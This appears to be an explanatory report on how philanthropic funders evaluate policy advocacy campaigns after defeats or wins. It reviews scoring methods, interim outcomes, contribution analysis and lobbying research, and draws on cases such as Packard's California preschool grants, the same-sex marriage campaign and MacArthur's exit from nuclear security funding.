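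A funder can tick off the conditions or score each from 1 to 5. To turn the scores into a likelihood of success, the funder averages them within each stage, converts each average into a likelihood, and multiplies the likelihoods for the remaining stages. Scoring the campaign twice, with and without the grant, gives an estimate of the grant's contribution. In a campaign to limit oil shale leasing on public land in the western United States, the estimated chance of success rose from about one in five to about one in two with the Western Energy Project's involvement.

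The averaging is a serious weakness. Suppose that a campaign has an excellent plan, excellent leaders and an excellent coalition (5 each), good public support (4) and no powerful champion in the legislature (1). Its average for the adoption stage is 4. If the other two stages also average 4, and a score of 4 means 80%, the estimated chance of success is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 51%.

If 1 meant 0% and 5 meant 100%, a score of 4 would mean 75%, and the same campaign's odds would be 42%. The article leaves the formula to be customised for each campaign, so two funders could give a campaign the same scores but calculate different odds.

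Both figures are far too high for a bill that nobody with power will advance, such as the genetic non-discrimination bill before 2007. The article multiplies the stages because strength in one area can't always make up for weakness in another. That is a good reason, and it also applies within the adoption stage, but the formula doesn't account for it there.

The checklist also has no separate condition for passage inside a larger bill, although one of the article's examples passed that way. A coalition had worked since 2005 to protect the Wyoming Range from oil and gas drilling. Its main champion, Senator Craig Thomas, died in 2007, and high fuel prices increased support for drilling. Thomas's successor, John Barrasso, took over the proposal, and Congress passed it in 2009 as part of a large package of public land bills.

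The article gives several such examples but doesn't report how often campaigns with a given estimate won. In one example, a campaign for a stronger state renewable energy requirement was estimated to have about a 90% chance of winning with Hewlett's support. That estimate may have been right, but 50CAN, with nine years of experience in state campaigns, won only 22% of its campaigns with large goals. A funder would need to compare many past estimates with their results before trusting a figure like 90%.

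Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt argued in an earlier article in the same magazine that this kind of scoring is mostly useless. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review article, they thought policymaking was too chaotic for anyone to judge a campaign's prospects this way and that funders should look for skilled advocates instead. The federal lobbying research gives their view some support, since even its best models left most of the variation in outcomes unexplained.

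But advocates are hard to judge too. Redstone's consultants cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who found that experts develop reliable intuition only in fairly regular environments where they can practise for a long time. Someone whose campaigns take seven years each gets few chances to learn, and one lucky win can make an average advocate look brilliant. Still, politics is partly regular, since success rates differ severalfold between policy areas and committee chairs do much better than other members.

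The checklist helps identify what a campaign is missing. The Western Energy Project used it and discovered that the officials it was courting had no authority to make the decision. To estimate the odds of passage, a funder would do better to start from the record of similar campaigns and then adjust for whoever is blocking this one.

### What to look for after a defeat

A campaign can redraft its bill, recruit cosponsors and look for a better-placed sponsor. It has little control over elections, disasters or when major laws expire, but it can have a proposal ready for when they happen.

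| Predictor | What to look for after a defeat | Strength of evidence | Can the campaign change it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More moderate proposal | Former opponents name changes that would win their votes | Moderate for bills in general, weak for revised bills | Yes |
| Cross-party support | New cosponsors from the other party, especially on the committee handling the bill | Moderate, but the effect is small | Yes |
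| Well-placed sponsor | A committee chair or effective majority-party member takes over the bill | Strong for position, moderate for personal skill | Partly |
| Larger bill to carry it | A chair agrees to put the text in a bill that has to pass | Strong that this is common, weak on which proposals get in | Partly |
| Adoption by states | Similar states pass the policy and their officials speak up for it | Mixed | Partly |
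| Public support | Majorities among both parties' voters | Moderate, but often not enough | Rarely |
| Departure of whoever blocked it | A new president, chair or majority | Moderate for presidents, mainly case histories for chairs | No |
| Policy window | An expiring law, or a disaster that the proposal would address | Weak as a forecast | No, but it can prepare |

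## Judging progress before a law passes

An advocacy group whose bill has just died can usually still give its funder a long list of meetings, briefings, news articles and new cosponsors. But a group can be busy for years without bringing a law any closer. Before renewing the grant, the funder needs to know whether the work changed anything that affects the bill's chances. Political scientists and professional evaluators disagree about how well anyone can judge this.

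### Judging the campaign or the campaigners

Teles and Schmitt criticize scoring campaigns by formula in *The Elusive Craft of Evaluating Advocacy* (Stanford Social Innovation Review, 2011). They compare the campaign for US health care reform with the one for a cap-and-trade law to limit greenhouse gases. Both had plenty of money, many years of preparation and some business support. Congress passed health care reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck, in which case the results are weak evidence of which campaign was better.

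Teles and Schmitt did not think interim goals solved the problem. A win in one state may depend on local circumstances, a small reform can let politicians feel they have dealt with an issue, and an early success can alert opponents. They therefore advised funders to judge organisations by their "strategic capacity", meaning their ability to read political changes, understand the opposition and adapt. Under this approach, grant officers would follow the politics closely, read their grantees' work and ask others in the field which groups they trust, allowing for rivals often being too harsh and friends too generous.

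Teles and Schmitt also wanted funders to spread their money over many organisations and strategies, and to judge the total return over the longest feasible period. That makes sense when most campaigns fail, but it takes many grants to learn anything from the total. Suppose a funder supports ten unrelated campaigns, each with a 10% chance of winning during its grant. All ten will fail about 35% of the time. If the funder has chosen badly and each has only a 5% chance, all ten will fail about 60% of the time. Ten failures are therefore weak evidence of bad choices. With fifty campaigns, the chance of no wins would be about 0.5% if each had a 10% chance of winning, and about 8% if each had a 5% chance.

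When a campaign is expected to take years, weak organisations can also blame every defeat on bad luck. To guard against this, a funder needs a record of what the organisation expected to happen and how it responded when events went differently.

Several evaluators replied to Teles and Schmitt on the Stanford Social Innovation Review website in May 2011. David Devlin-Foltz of the Aspen Institute agreed that evaluation could rarely establish exactly who had caused a change, but said it could help advocates find out which of their assumptions were wrong. Julia Coffman and Tanya Beer of the Center for Evaluation Innovation pointed to a decade of new methods. Teles and Schmitt answered that one of these tools was a menu of 43 activities, interim outcomes and impacts that evaluators could pick from as they liked. They said evaluators who used it were still relying on their own judgment and might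 as well admit it. They also thought the new tools didn't take enough account of opponents.

Coffman later argued that experiments are not the only credible way to study cause and effect. One alternative is process tracing, in which an evaluator gathers evidence for several explanations of an outcome and works out which fits best. Coffman writes in *Week 9*, a post on the BetterEvaluation site, that Oxfam GB had outside evaluators do this for about eight of its campaigns a year. Oxfam GB chose the campaigns at random, which may matter as much as the method because it kept staff from putting forward only their successes.

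Methods for evaluating policy advocacy exist, but *Evaluating advocacy* (Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues, 2017) analysed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy and found none that concerned attempts to change policy. All of them concerned attempts to change how individuals or groups behave.

By 2023, when the consultancy Firetail interviewed Teles and Schmitt, the gap between the two camps had narrowed. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Schmitt says the evaluation field has absorbed some of their ideas. Teles describes their article as a shield people could use against unreasonable demands from donors, and says he is "not a complete measurement nihilist". He would ask what an organisation measures to improve its own work, but worries that the measure becomes an audit once a donor starts looking at it.

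Teles also compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers. Success depends mostly on the spin, but advocates need a bullet loaded when their moment comes. He thinks nobody can evaluate this. That seems too pessimistic, because a funder can check whether a group has an up-to-date draft bill, a willing sponsor and good contacts on the committee, even if nobody knows when these things will be useful.

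### A theory of change and interim outcomes

A theory of change is a written account of how a campaign's work should lead to a law. In an example from Naeve and colleagues, advocates recruit allies and take their message to the public and to policymakers. Some of the policymakers become champions and negotiate the new policy. Each step depends on assumptions, such as that politicians listen to the public. A theory for a single bill should be more specific and name the people who can block the bill and what might change their minds.

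Writing a theory of change takes mainly staff time. Hopkins (2021), in *Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis*, suggests either a full-day workshop or a series of individual conversations. By itself, the document shows only whether the plan makes sense. A group can also make its theory so vague that any result would fit, so the funder should ask what the group would expect to see after one year if the theory were wrong.

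The theory also helps to select interim outcomes, the changes short of adoption that a funder uses to judge progress. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, recommend asking "so what?" about each one, to check whether we would learn something we really need to know if it were achieved. The number of meetings an advocacy group holds is a poor measure by that standard, because the group largely controls it. A legislator's office returning the group's calls or asking for its advice is a better sign of progress.

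| Easy to count | How it can mislead | Better evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meetings | The group can hold more of them with offices that already agree | An office that had refused to help now asks for advice |
| Cosponsors | The group can sign up reliable allies who have no influence over the bill | A former sceptic on the relevant committee signs |
| Media mentions | Friendly outlets can repeat the same story | Legislators use the argument without prompting |
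| Report downloads | Supporters may be the only readers | Committee staff use the report in drafting |

Scoring systems can have the same weakness. In an example from Devlin-Foltz and Fagen, a scorecard awards a member of Congress 1 to 5 points for each action on an issue. A member who attends an event, expresses interest in attending another, posts a comment online, speaks favourably to the press and signs a press release gets 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 6 points. A member who does none of this but takes the issue to other policymakers gets only 5. If a funder adds up the points, a group can improve its results by collecting small favours. Looking at each member's most valuable action would make that harder.

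Counting a group's actions is easy because the group already has most of the records. It is harder to agree on a few outcomes before the grant starts, including some the group could fail to achieve, and to record what opponents do as well.

### Interviews and ratings

Groups tend to overestimate how much legislators have noticed their work. To test this for a campaign for universal preschool in California, the Harvard Family Research Project developed bellwether interviews. The project's *Evaluating an Issue's Position on the Policy Agenda* describes bellwethers as influential people whose jobs require them to follow a wide range of policy issues.

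The evaluator chooses which kinds of people to interview, such as legislators, journalists and business leaders. At least half should have no special connection to the issue, and none should know beforehand which policy the interview is about. In California, the interviewers first asked which three issues were at the top of the state's policy agenda, and only later asked about preschool and its chances over the next five years. If people bring up the issue without prompting, it has probably gained attention.

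This method is fairly expensive. Coffman and Reed report in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* that the project's evaluators interviewed 40 people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008. The secrecy makes the answers hard to manipulate, but a group could still bias the results by suggesting friendly people to interview. The interviews also measure attention better than they measure votes, because a narrow bill could pass inside a larger one without being among anyone's top three issues.

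The Harvard researchers also developed a cheaper method because they thought counts of bills and cosponsors were inadequate. At least three to five advocates rate each policymaker's support for the proposal and influence over it from 1 to 4, and their own confidence in those ratings from 1 to 3. A legislator who has only spoken favourably in private gets a 2 for support, and a well-known champion gets a 4. Repeating the ratings each year shows whether support is growing.

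Advocates usually know most of this, so the ratings take little extra work. But the advocates are rating the results of their own lobbying, and may become more generous as the renewal date approaches. The funder can ask for the evidence behind each increase and have someone outside the campaign rate the same people. It should also look at the individual scores because, as with the nine-condition checklist, the average can be good even when one person is blocking the bill.

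A short debrief after a burst of activity, such as a committee fight, can record what happened in private while people still remember it. Innovation Network, an evaluation firm, began holding these debriefs in 2006 during a campaign for immigration reform, when coalition leaders were too busy for ordinary interviews. Debriefs take little of advocates' time, but participants may exaggerate their own part, so an evaluator should compare their accounts with those of officials and opponents.

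### Contribution analysis

Suppose that a sceptical legislator now supports the bill. The group may have persuaded her, or she may have responded to a news story, her constituents or party leaders. Contribution analysis is a way of testing whether the advocacy was a likely cause. John Mayne, an adviser on public-sector performance, described six steps in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 guide for an agricultural research programme:

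1. Decide which question about cause and effect to answer, and how certain the answer needs to be.
2. Write down how the programme should have produced the result, and what else could have produced it.
3. Gather the existing evidence.
4. Draft an account of the programme's contribution and identify its weak points.
5. Collect more evidence on those points.
6. Revise the account, and repeat the last steps if necessary.

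*Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, by Kane, Levine and colleagues, adapts contribution analysis to US policy campaigns and adds a seventh step, using the findings to improve the work.

Some evidence distinguishes between explanations much better than other evidence. If the group claims to have persuaded the legislator in person, there should be a record that they met. Having no record would count heavily against the claim, but a record would prove little, because legislators meet many people who don't persuade them. An amendment by the legislator that repeats an unusual phrase from the group's draft would be stronger evidence, because the rival explanations could not easily account for it. Naeve and colleagues use "certainty" for how strongly we should expect to find the evidence if the claim is true, and "uniqueness" for how hard it is to explain the evidence any other way.

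The full method is slow. The five advocacy evaluations Hopkins describes took between 6 and 18 months, or a quarter to three-quarters of a two-year grant. The teams, each with fewer than ten people, rarely had the resources to investigate more than a handful of rival explanations. At a conference session on the method, nobody in the audience said they had carried out all six steps fully and in order. Evaluators also need access to officials, who may not want to credit outsiders. In Germany, Hopkins's team could not interview a member of parliament during long coalition talks, and had to soften some of its findings.

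At best, the analysis shows that a contribution is plausible, and Hopkins considers it unsuitable for calculating a return on investment. Because the analysis starts from the group's own theory, evaluators can easily look for evidence that confirms that theory, especially if the group also picks the interviewees. Hopkins recommends starting from the outcome and working backwards, and assigning one team member at each meeting to challenge biased reasoning. A funder also shouldn't let grantees choose only their successes for evaluation.

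### Why one group can rarely claim a law

Animal Ask, an organisation that researches lobbying campaigns for animals, reviewed the academic research and concluded that it could not yet provide an average effect of lobbying that a funder could apply to a particular campaign. The review found 16 studies that estimated how often lobbying succeeds. The 14 observational studies gave figures close to 50%, perhaps because most issues have two sides and one side's win is the other's loss. If so, the figure would be near 50% whether or not lobbying changed any outcomes.

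Only one study in the review had a control group that could isolate the effect of lobbying. In New Hampshire, an anti-smoking coalition emailed 72 state legislators about a bill on smoke-free workplaces and did not email another 71. On a motion to set the bill aside, 62% of the emailed legislators voted in the bill's favor, compared with 48% of the others. On the vote to pass it, the figures were 50% and 42%. In a simple comparison, each difference has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, so either could be due to chance. Even a clear effect on votes wouldn't show how often lobbying changes whether a bill passes.

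More recent experiments were less encouraging. In *The Limits of Lobbying* (2023), Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer report four experiments with three lobbyists in two state legislatures. They found no evidence that the lobbyists' expertise changed legislators' positions. This is reason to doubt that supplying information is enough, but a campaign can also work through voters, allied companies or a well-placed sponsor. Few researchers have linked lobbying to bills' final outcomes, partly because few legislatures publish which groups lobbied on each bill, as Butler and Miller point out in *Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (2022).

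Another approach is to ask officials which groups influenced a law, but they may give some credit to any group with a plausible name. To account for this, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, included a group that did not exist when it studied a school choice law in Louisiana for *Measuring the Influence of Education Advocacy*. The fictitious group's score served as the zero point for the real ones. A real group that scores no higher has a weak claim to influence, and even a high score measures only the group's reputation. According to the Cato Institute, the Brookings researchers acknowledged that Governor Bobby Jindal was far more responsible for the Louisiana law than any advocacy group.

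Funders should be sceptical of precise shares of credit for a law. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review article on the nine-condition checklist, consultants put the contribution of nonprofit groups to the Wyoming Range law at around 60%, but offered no comparison with a similar campaign without nonprofit support.

Shares of credit also don't have to add up to 100%. If a law needed both a research group and a grassroots group to pass, each can truthfully say that the law would have failed without its work, but a funder who supported both would still have only one law to count. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen warn that insisting on sole credit can also damage a coalition, because it gives every member a reason to claim the win. It makes more sense to ask each group what it changed and who outside the group can confirm it.

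### An invented example: a bill dies in committee

Suppose a donor funds a group for two years while it campaigns for a federal bill to require AI developers to report serious incidents. The bill goes to a House committee, gets no hearing and lapses. In its final report, the group lists 140 meetings with congressional offices, three policy papers and an increase in cosponsors from 6 to 31.

Those figures are compatible with a campaign that is close to a hearing and with one that is getting nowhere. To find out which it is, a reviewer could compare the original theory of change with what happened, check the record of each new cosponsor, and read the successive drafts of the bill. About a dozen interviews might be enough, divided among committee staff from both parties, opponents of the bill and people who follow Congress but have no stake in it. The reviewer should hold them before the Congress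 ends, because some of the staff may leave. Here are two sets of findings, both consistent with the group's report:

| Evidence | Findings that favour renewal | Findings that do not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Theory of change | The group expected the chair to refuse at first and set out to win over two members she trusts; one now supports the bill | The group expected a hearing in the first year, did not get one and kept the same plan |
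| The 25 new cosponsors | Four sit on the committee, and two of them had previously refused | None sits on the committee, and nearly all had backed similar bills |
| Committee staff | They can name the chair's remaining objection and have asked the group for new wording | They remember the meetings but cannot explain what the bill would do |
| Opponents | One trade association has told staff it could accept a narrower definition of an incident | Two more associations have hired lobbyists, and the group has no response |
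| Rival explanations | The two former sceptics changed position after the group answered their objections, before any major news coverage | The few offices that became more interested did so after a widely reported accident, and do not mention the group |

The first set gives the donor good reason to renew. The bill may still fail, and the low average for defeated bills is still the starting point for judging its chances, but the people blocking it have begun to shift their positions and the group seems to have helped. In the second set, the same number of meetings has produced little that would help the bill in the next Congress. The donor should not renew for the same plan, but could still support the group's other work if people in the field think highly of it.

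Real findings would probably be more mixed. The chair might, for example, promise a hearing because of the accident rather than the group's work. That would improve the bill's chances but would not by itself justify another grant. The donor would also need to know whether the group could contribute something useful to the hearing that nobody else would, such as workable bill text or credible witnesses.

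## When funders stayed after a defeat and when they stopped

Foundations seldom explain publicly why they kept funding a campaign after a defeat or why they stopped, but three cases are unusually well documented. The Packard Foundation kept funding preschool advocacy in California after voters rejected universal preschool. A group of donors kept funding the campaign for same-sex marriage through years of state bans. The MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear security work after about four decades because it no longer expected to reach its goals in time.

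### Preschool in California: a ten-year promise and a lost vote

In March 2003 the board of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation approved a ten-year effort to make voluntary preschool available to every three- and four-year-old in California, the Harvard Family Research Project reported. By the end of 2012 the foundation had spent $77.1 million on 417 grants, according to its *Early Childhood Education in California* (2014). The money paid for research, model programmes in selected communities, and advocacy.

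Calls for universal preschool in California predated the grants. In the 1990s a state task force called for preschool for all three- and four-year-olds, and a master plan for education repeated the call in 2002. Neither led to a programme, according to *On the Cusp in California* (Jacobson, 2009), a report for the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank.

Advocates then went to the voters. Rob Reiner, a film director who had already won a tobacco tax for early childhood programmes, promoted Proposition 82. It would have put an extra 1.7% tax on individual incomes above $400,000 to pay for free half-day preschool for all four-year-olds. Voters rejected it in June 2006 by 60.8% to 39.2%, according to Ballotpedia's *California Proposition 82 (2006)*.

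Proposition 82 lost heavily, with 39.2% of the vote. In the towns where land referendums had failed by less than ten points, support rose by an average of 10.7 points at the next vote. Even that increase would have left Proposition 82 at 49.9%, just short of a majority.

Jacobson gives several reasons for the defeat. Bruce Fuller, a professor at Berkeley, argued that at least $1.4 billion of the estimated $2.4 billion a year would subsidise parents who could already afford preschool. Many childcare providers were also opposed because they feared losing older children to public schools, and they relied on the income from those children to cover the higher cost of looking after babies and toddlers. The measure required every preschool teacher to have a bachelor's degree, which critics thought would push out bilingual staff. The defeat also damaged the coalition, because many people who worked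 in early childhood education soured on universal preschool after the vote.

There were smaller gains, however. Later in 2006 Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger signed a law creating a preschool and literacy programme for about 7,000 children. Annual spending on the main state preschool programme also grew by more than $128 million between the 2003–04 and 2007–08 budget years.

Packard had commissioned the Harvard Family Research Project to evaluate the grants while they were under way. The Project used its bellwether interviews and policymaker ratings, tracked media coverage and policy changes, and read grantees' reports. It held the interviews in 2005 and 2008, before and after the lost vote, so they could have shown whether preschool had dropped off the state's agenda. *Preschool for California's Children* (Coffman, Weiss and colleagues, 2009) instead reported a strong community of advocates,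 and support among policymakers where there had been almost none. It also suggested changes to the grantmaking that would improve the chances of policies for the children who needed preschool most. Critics of Proposition 82 had wanted the money to go to those children.

Packard paid these evaluators, and some of their conclusions were hard to test. For example, they wrote that without Packard's grantees, preschool funding "could have been an easy target for spending cuts", but nobody knows what legislators would have cut. The evaluators also changed course at several points, either because a method was not working or because the foundation's strategy had shifted, according to Parker's *Evaluation of the David and Lucile Packard Foundation’s Preschool for California’s Children*, a case study for foundation staff. These changes made the findings more useful to the people running the programme,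 but a board needs at least some measures that stay the same to know how far a programme has come since it began.

The midpoint findings cannot explain why Packard stayed in 2006, because they came out almost three years later. Packard's ten-year promise probably mattered more. The vote came in the programme's fourth year, when no renewal was due, so the staff could change tactics without first defending the programme's existence.

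In October 2009 California had a gap of more than a quarter of its budget, and Jacobson thought universal preschool was unlikely soon. The following year Schwarzenegger signed a law creating transitional kindergarten, a new public school grade for four-year-olds with autumn birthdays. It served far fewer children than Proposition 82 would have, but it didn't require voters to approve a new tax. Packard then paid for a study of the grade, which found that children who attended were ahead of their peers in maths, problem solving and literacy. When the next governor, Jerry Brown, proposed cuts, advocates defeated them.

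The original goal was still unmet at the 2013 deadline. The Packard Foundation said all the four-year-olds who most needed preschool could now get it, and the number of legislators championing preschool had doubled since 2003. It acknowledged that few three-year-olds had access and that California met only four of ten national quality standards. It extended its commitment to 2023 but changed its aim to the quality of early learning from birth to age five. In Fresno, for instance, it supported training for adults who work with young children learning two languages, and in 2020 the state education department helped expand the training across California.

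Governor Gavin Newsom made preschool a priority when he took office in 2019. In 2021 he signed a law for universal preschool, which would gradually open transitional kindergarten to all four-year-olds. The law came 18 years after Packard's programme began and 15 years after the lost vote. The Packard Foundation's *Children, Families, and Communities Program* (2024) projected that the state's preschool programme would serve up to 400,000 children by 2026.

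The same brochure describes the 2003 goal as high-quality preschool for all four-year-olds, but in the documents from 2003, 2009 and 2014 the goal covers three-year-olds as well. The 2021 law is therefore a full win by the brochure's wording, but a partial win that came eight years late by the original. The change may not have been dishonest, since people easily remember a goal as the thing they eventually got. Still, a funder who relied on the brochure would overestimate how much of its original aim the programme achieved.

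The size of the prize helps to explain why staying could make sense even at poor odds. Proposition 82 would have raised about 31 times as much each year as Packard spent in its first ten. Suppose that those grants brought forward 400,000 preschool places by a single year. They would then have cost

$77.1 million ÷ 400,000 ≈ $193 per place,

and if they had only a one-in-ten chance of doing so, the expected cost would be about $1,930. This counts only the foundation's money, because the state pays for the teaching, and it leaves open whether the grants had any such effect. But it shows that a funder can fail most of the time in a campaign like this and still do well on average.

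### Same-sex marriage: a plan that allowed for losses

In 2004 eleven funders formed the Civil Marriage Collaborative to support the campaign for same-sex marriage state by state. They pooled more than $20 million over its lifetime, according to Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors' *Civil Marriage Collaborative* (2018). The money could go only to charities, so most of it paid for public education and very little for lobbying.

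Voters in thirteen states approved constitutional bans on same-sex marriage that year. By early 2005 the funders and their leading grantees had agreed on a joint strategy, the "10-10-10-20" roadmap. The numbers stood for ten states with full marriage rights, ten with civil unions or something close to them, ten with more limited recognition, and twenty where advocates would mainly try to shift opinion. Soskis (2018), in *Philanthropy’s Role in The Fight for Marriage Equality*, counts the roadmap among the main events of the campaign.

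The plan allowed the campaign to turn to the federal government and the Supreme Court before it had won in most states. A new ban in a conservative state was therefore a loss but no reason to abandon the strategy. A funder who looked only at the number of states with bans would have seen the campaign's position get worse for years.

California's Proposition 8 in 2008 was a harder defeat, because it took away marriage rights that couples already had, in a state where the campaign had expected to win. The Collaborative kept funding the campaign and paid for Freedom to Marry's new message about love and commitment. Campaigners used it in Maine, Maryland, Minnesota and Washington in 2012 and won all four votes.

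Some of the money had no renewal date that could fall just after Proposition 8, so it would have kept coming whatever voters did. Ric Weiland, one of Microsoft's first employees, left nearly $68 million to the Pride Foundation, which received it from his estate in 2008. About 70% was for ten leading gay rights organisations, spread over a decade. Activists later said the money had steadied young organisations and helped them through the recession with few staff losses.

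The Collaborative and Freedom to Marry also commissioned formal evaluations of their work in individual states. Soskis, a historian who reviewed the campaign for the large US grantmaker Open Philanthropy, considers these evaluations the most rigorous evidence of what donors contributed. Many of the other accounts came from people who worked on the campaign or writers who followed one part of it closely.

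The donors' effect on the outcome is still hard to judge. Evan Wolfson, the founder of Freedom to Marry, estimated that private donors gave $120 million to the marriage campaign, so the Collaborative's pool was about a sixth of the total. His estimate excludes the much larger sum given to gay rights in general. The hundred largest foundation donors gave $784.3 million to those broader causes between 2010 and 2015 alone. Soskis thinks the campaign probably could not have won so quickly without donors, but finds it much harder to say whether it would eventually have won without them.

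Another reason not to give established funders too much credit is that the donors who were later so patient missed the case that put marriage on the national agenda. In 1990, three couples in Hawaii wanted to challenge the state's marriage law, but the American Civil Liberties Union and Lambda Legal, a leading gay rights law group, both declined the case. The couples raised money from small local donors, and their lawyer worked for half the usual fee. Most national groups paid little attention until the state's supreme court ruled in the couples' favour in 1993. A funder who asked the leading organisations in 1990 whether marriage was worth supporting would probably have been told no.

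### Nuclear security: deadlines that no longer looked possible

The MacArthur Foundation began funding work on nuclear weapons in the 1980s. In 2015 it started to concentrate its money on a few large programmes with fixed lifetimes, which it called Big Bets. One of them was Nuclear Challenges. Its goal for 2025 was a more stable international system for disarmament, preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and peaceful nuclear energy. Its goal for 2030 was for countries to be widely committed to negotiating an agreement on weapons-usable material, the highly enriched uranium and plutonium used to make bombs.

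The MacArthur Foundation gave just over $100 million from 2015 to 2020, according to its *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*. The political setbacks of those years included the United States' withdrawal in 2018 from the 2015 agreement limiting Iran's nuclear programme, which MacArthur had regarded as a promising example of diplomacy.

MacArthur had hired ORS Impact, an evaluation firm, in November 2017. The foundation says the evaluation was meant to assess whether the strategy had contributed to progress towards its two goals within the Big Bet's timeframe. Every Big Bet also had a midpoint review, and Valerie Chang, the managing director in charge of the nuclear team, told Inside Philanthropy that the foundation based its decision to leave on the information from that review (*How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*). The foundation made the decision at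 the end of 2020. It explained in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* that it did not see "a line of sight" to its ambitious goals in the time allowed.

The MacArthur Foundation ended its nuclear funding gradually. Its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* reports that it spent about $30 million more on 52 closing grants and investments between 2021 and 2024, to strengthen the field before the money ended, partly by bringing in new people. Over the planned three years, the closing grants came to about $10 million a year, down from about $17 million a year before.

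MacArthur's former nuclear grantees had few other funders to turn to. The foundation estimated that it had been providing about 45% of all philanthropic money for civil society groups working on nuclear issues. It was closing four Big Bets within a few years, and Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reported that grantees saw the most acute trouble in the nuclear field, which was already small. The grantees Inside Philanthropy interviewed were all grateful to MacArthur, and some said its staff had helped them find other donors. But people tend to be polite about a foundation that may fund them again, so their reports of difficulty probably deserve more weight than their thanks.

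A little over a year after the decision, Russia invaded Ukraine and threatened to use nuclear weapons. The timing looks terrible, but MacArthur could not have known this would happen, and its forecast has held up. The system was supposed to have become more stable by 2025, but in June of that year Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

However, the decision to leave could still be wrong even if the forecast was correct. ORS Impact's question was narrower than the foundation's decision. A foundation whose strategy will not stabilise the world's nuclear politics by 2025 can leave, but it can also set a smaller goal or return to general support for the field. Much of this work is also meant to prevent something from happening, and success then looks much like no progress.

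MacArthur had good reason to take its own deadlines seriously, because almost any programme can go on forever if the importance of its subject is enough to justify it. But lack of progress was probably not the only cause of the exit. The Big Bets were designed to be temporary, and the review took place under a new president, John Palfrey, appointed in 2019. MacArthur's stated reason concerned its deadlines, not a better use for the money, and none of this shows that the money did more good elsewhere.

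### The climate bill of 2010 and three explanations of its defeat

MacArthur knew which goal it was missing and why, but after the US climate bill failed in 2010, people who had watched the campaign for it disagreed about what had gone wrong.

In June 2009 the House passed a cap-and-trade bill, 219 to 212, that would have limited total greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade emission permits. In July 2010 Senate leaders gave up on finding 60 votes for a version of it. Levine wrote in *how to evaluate advocacy* that the effort had "fizzled for now" while health care reform had become law, and that donors needed a way to learn from the difference.

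One explanation was bad circumstances. The country was in a deep slump, which made higher energy prices hard to defend. Health care had used up much of the Senate's time, and several Democrats came from states that produced coal or oil. A funder who believed this could reasonably have kept funding the same grantees and waited for a better Congress.

Theda Skocpol, a political scientist at Harvard, put more of the blame on strategy. In a 2013 report she argued that the large environmental groups had negotiated with companies and legislators in Washington but had built too little support in the rest of the country while Republicans were turning against climate policy. Her argument implies that funders were right to stay with the cause but should have changed the plan and given more of the money to organisers outside Washington.

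Teles and Schmitt suspected that luck explained why the health groups won and the climate groups lost. Levine agreed with them that donors should fund a range of groups, from radical outsiders to expert negotiators, and thought it could be a serious mistake to look for a recipe that works every time. On this view, a donor shouldn't punish the climate groups for losing or assume that the health groups had found the right method.

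Both sides of the argument can find support in the law that eventually passed. In August 2022 the Senate passed the Inflation Reduction Act, the same law that dealt with drug prices, by 51 to 50. It contained large tax credits and subsidies for clean energy but no cap on emissions. Those who had favoured waiting can point to the new Democratic majority, and Skocpol's side can point to the activists who pressed Democratic candidates for ambitious climate plans before the 2020 election. But the final text also depended on private negotiations with Joe Manchin, a senator from the coal state of West Virginia, which looks more like the inside bargaining that Skocpol criticised.

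A campaign for a national cap on emissions had still not won in 2022, twelve years after the defeat. Whether the campaign took twelve years to win or is still unfinished depends on what its funders had agreed to count as a partial win. Even the partial win did not fully last, because in 2025 a Republican Congress ended many of the 2022 tax credits early.

### Leaving after a win

Funders can also leave too soon after a win, which was the problem in the health care campaign. Seven years after the Affordable Care Act passed, Grantmakers In Health, a network of health foundations, warned that funders often suspend advocacy grants once they think they have won, then move on to new goals and grantees. It used the Act as its example. In 2012 the Supreme Court let states refuse the law's expansion of Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In July 2017 a bill to repeal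 parts of the law failed in the Senate by one vote.

When the grants end, the coalition lets its staff go and loses touch with officials, while an industry that dislikes the law can keep its lobbyists. The coalition is then less able to defend the law against the next attack. Officials may also be writing the detailed rules just as the advocates who know the law best are looking for other jobs.

It is harder to say how often this happens, because the warning rests on *No More Half Measures*, a brief drawn from interviews with foundation staff, advocates, evaluators and other experts. Interviews can show that people in the field see a common problem, but they don't measure how many laws fared worse because a funder left. Advocates also have an interest in longer grants.

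On children's health insurance, by contrast, Packard launched a network of state advocates in 2007 with the goal of insuring 95% of US children, and it was still supporting the network during the COVID-19 pandemic. By then the network was working partly to protect Medicaid coverage and was preparing for the end of the pandemic emergency, when an estimated 6.7 million children were at risk of losing their insurance. It also supported Oregon's plan to keep eligible children covered continuously from birth to age six, which other states have begun to copy. Joan Alker, who helps lead the network, told the Packard Foundation that its support had let advocates respond quickly as conditions changed. A new coalition would have had to hire people first.

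Some wins need less protection than this. The Civil Marriage Collaborative and Freedom to Marry both closed after the campaign for same-sex marriage had won. County clerks could carry out the 2015 Supreme Court ruling with new forms, and in most places they did so within days. Congress added some protection in 2022 with a law requiring the federal government to recognise these marriages. The ruling has not been overturned so far, but other gay rights groups stayed to defend it, so we don't know what would have happened if they had all left.

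California's preschool law, by contrast, needs thousands of classrooms and teachers. Getting Down to Facts, a research project on the state's schools, says the law's long-term impact will depend on how well the state carries it out. California still cannot accurately track enrolment, assess programme quality or measure long-term results.

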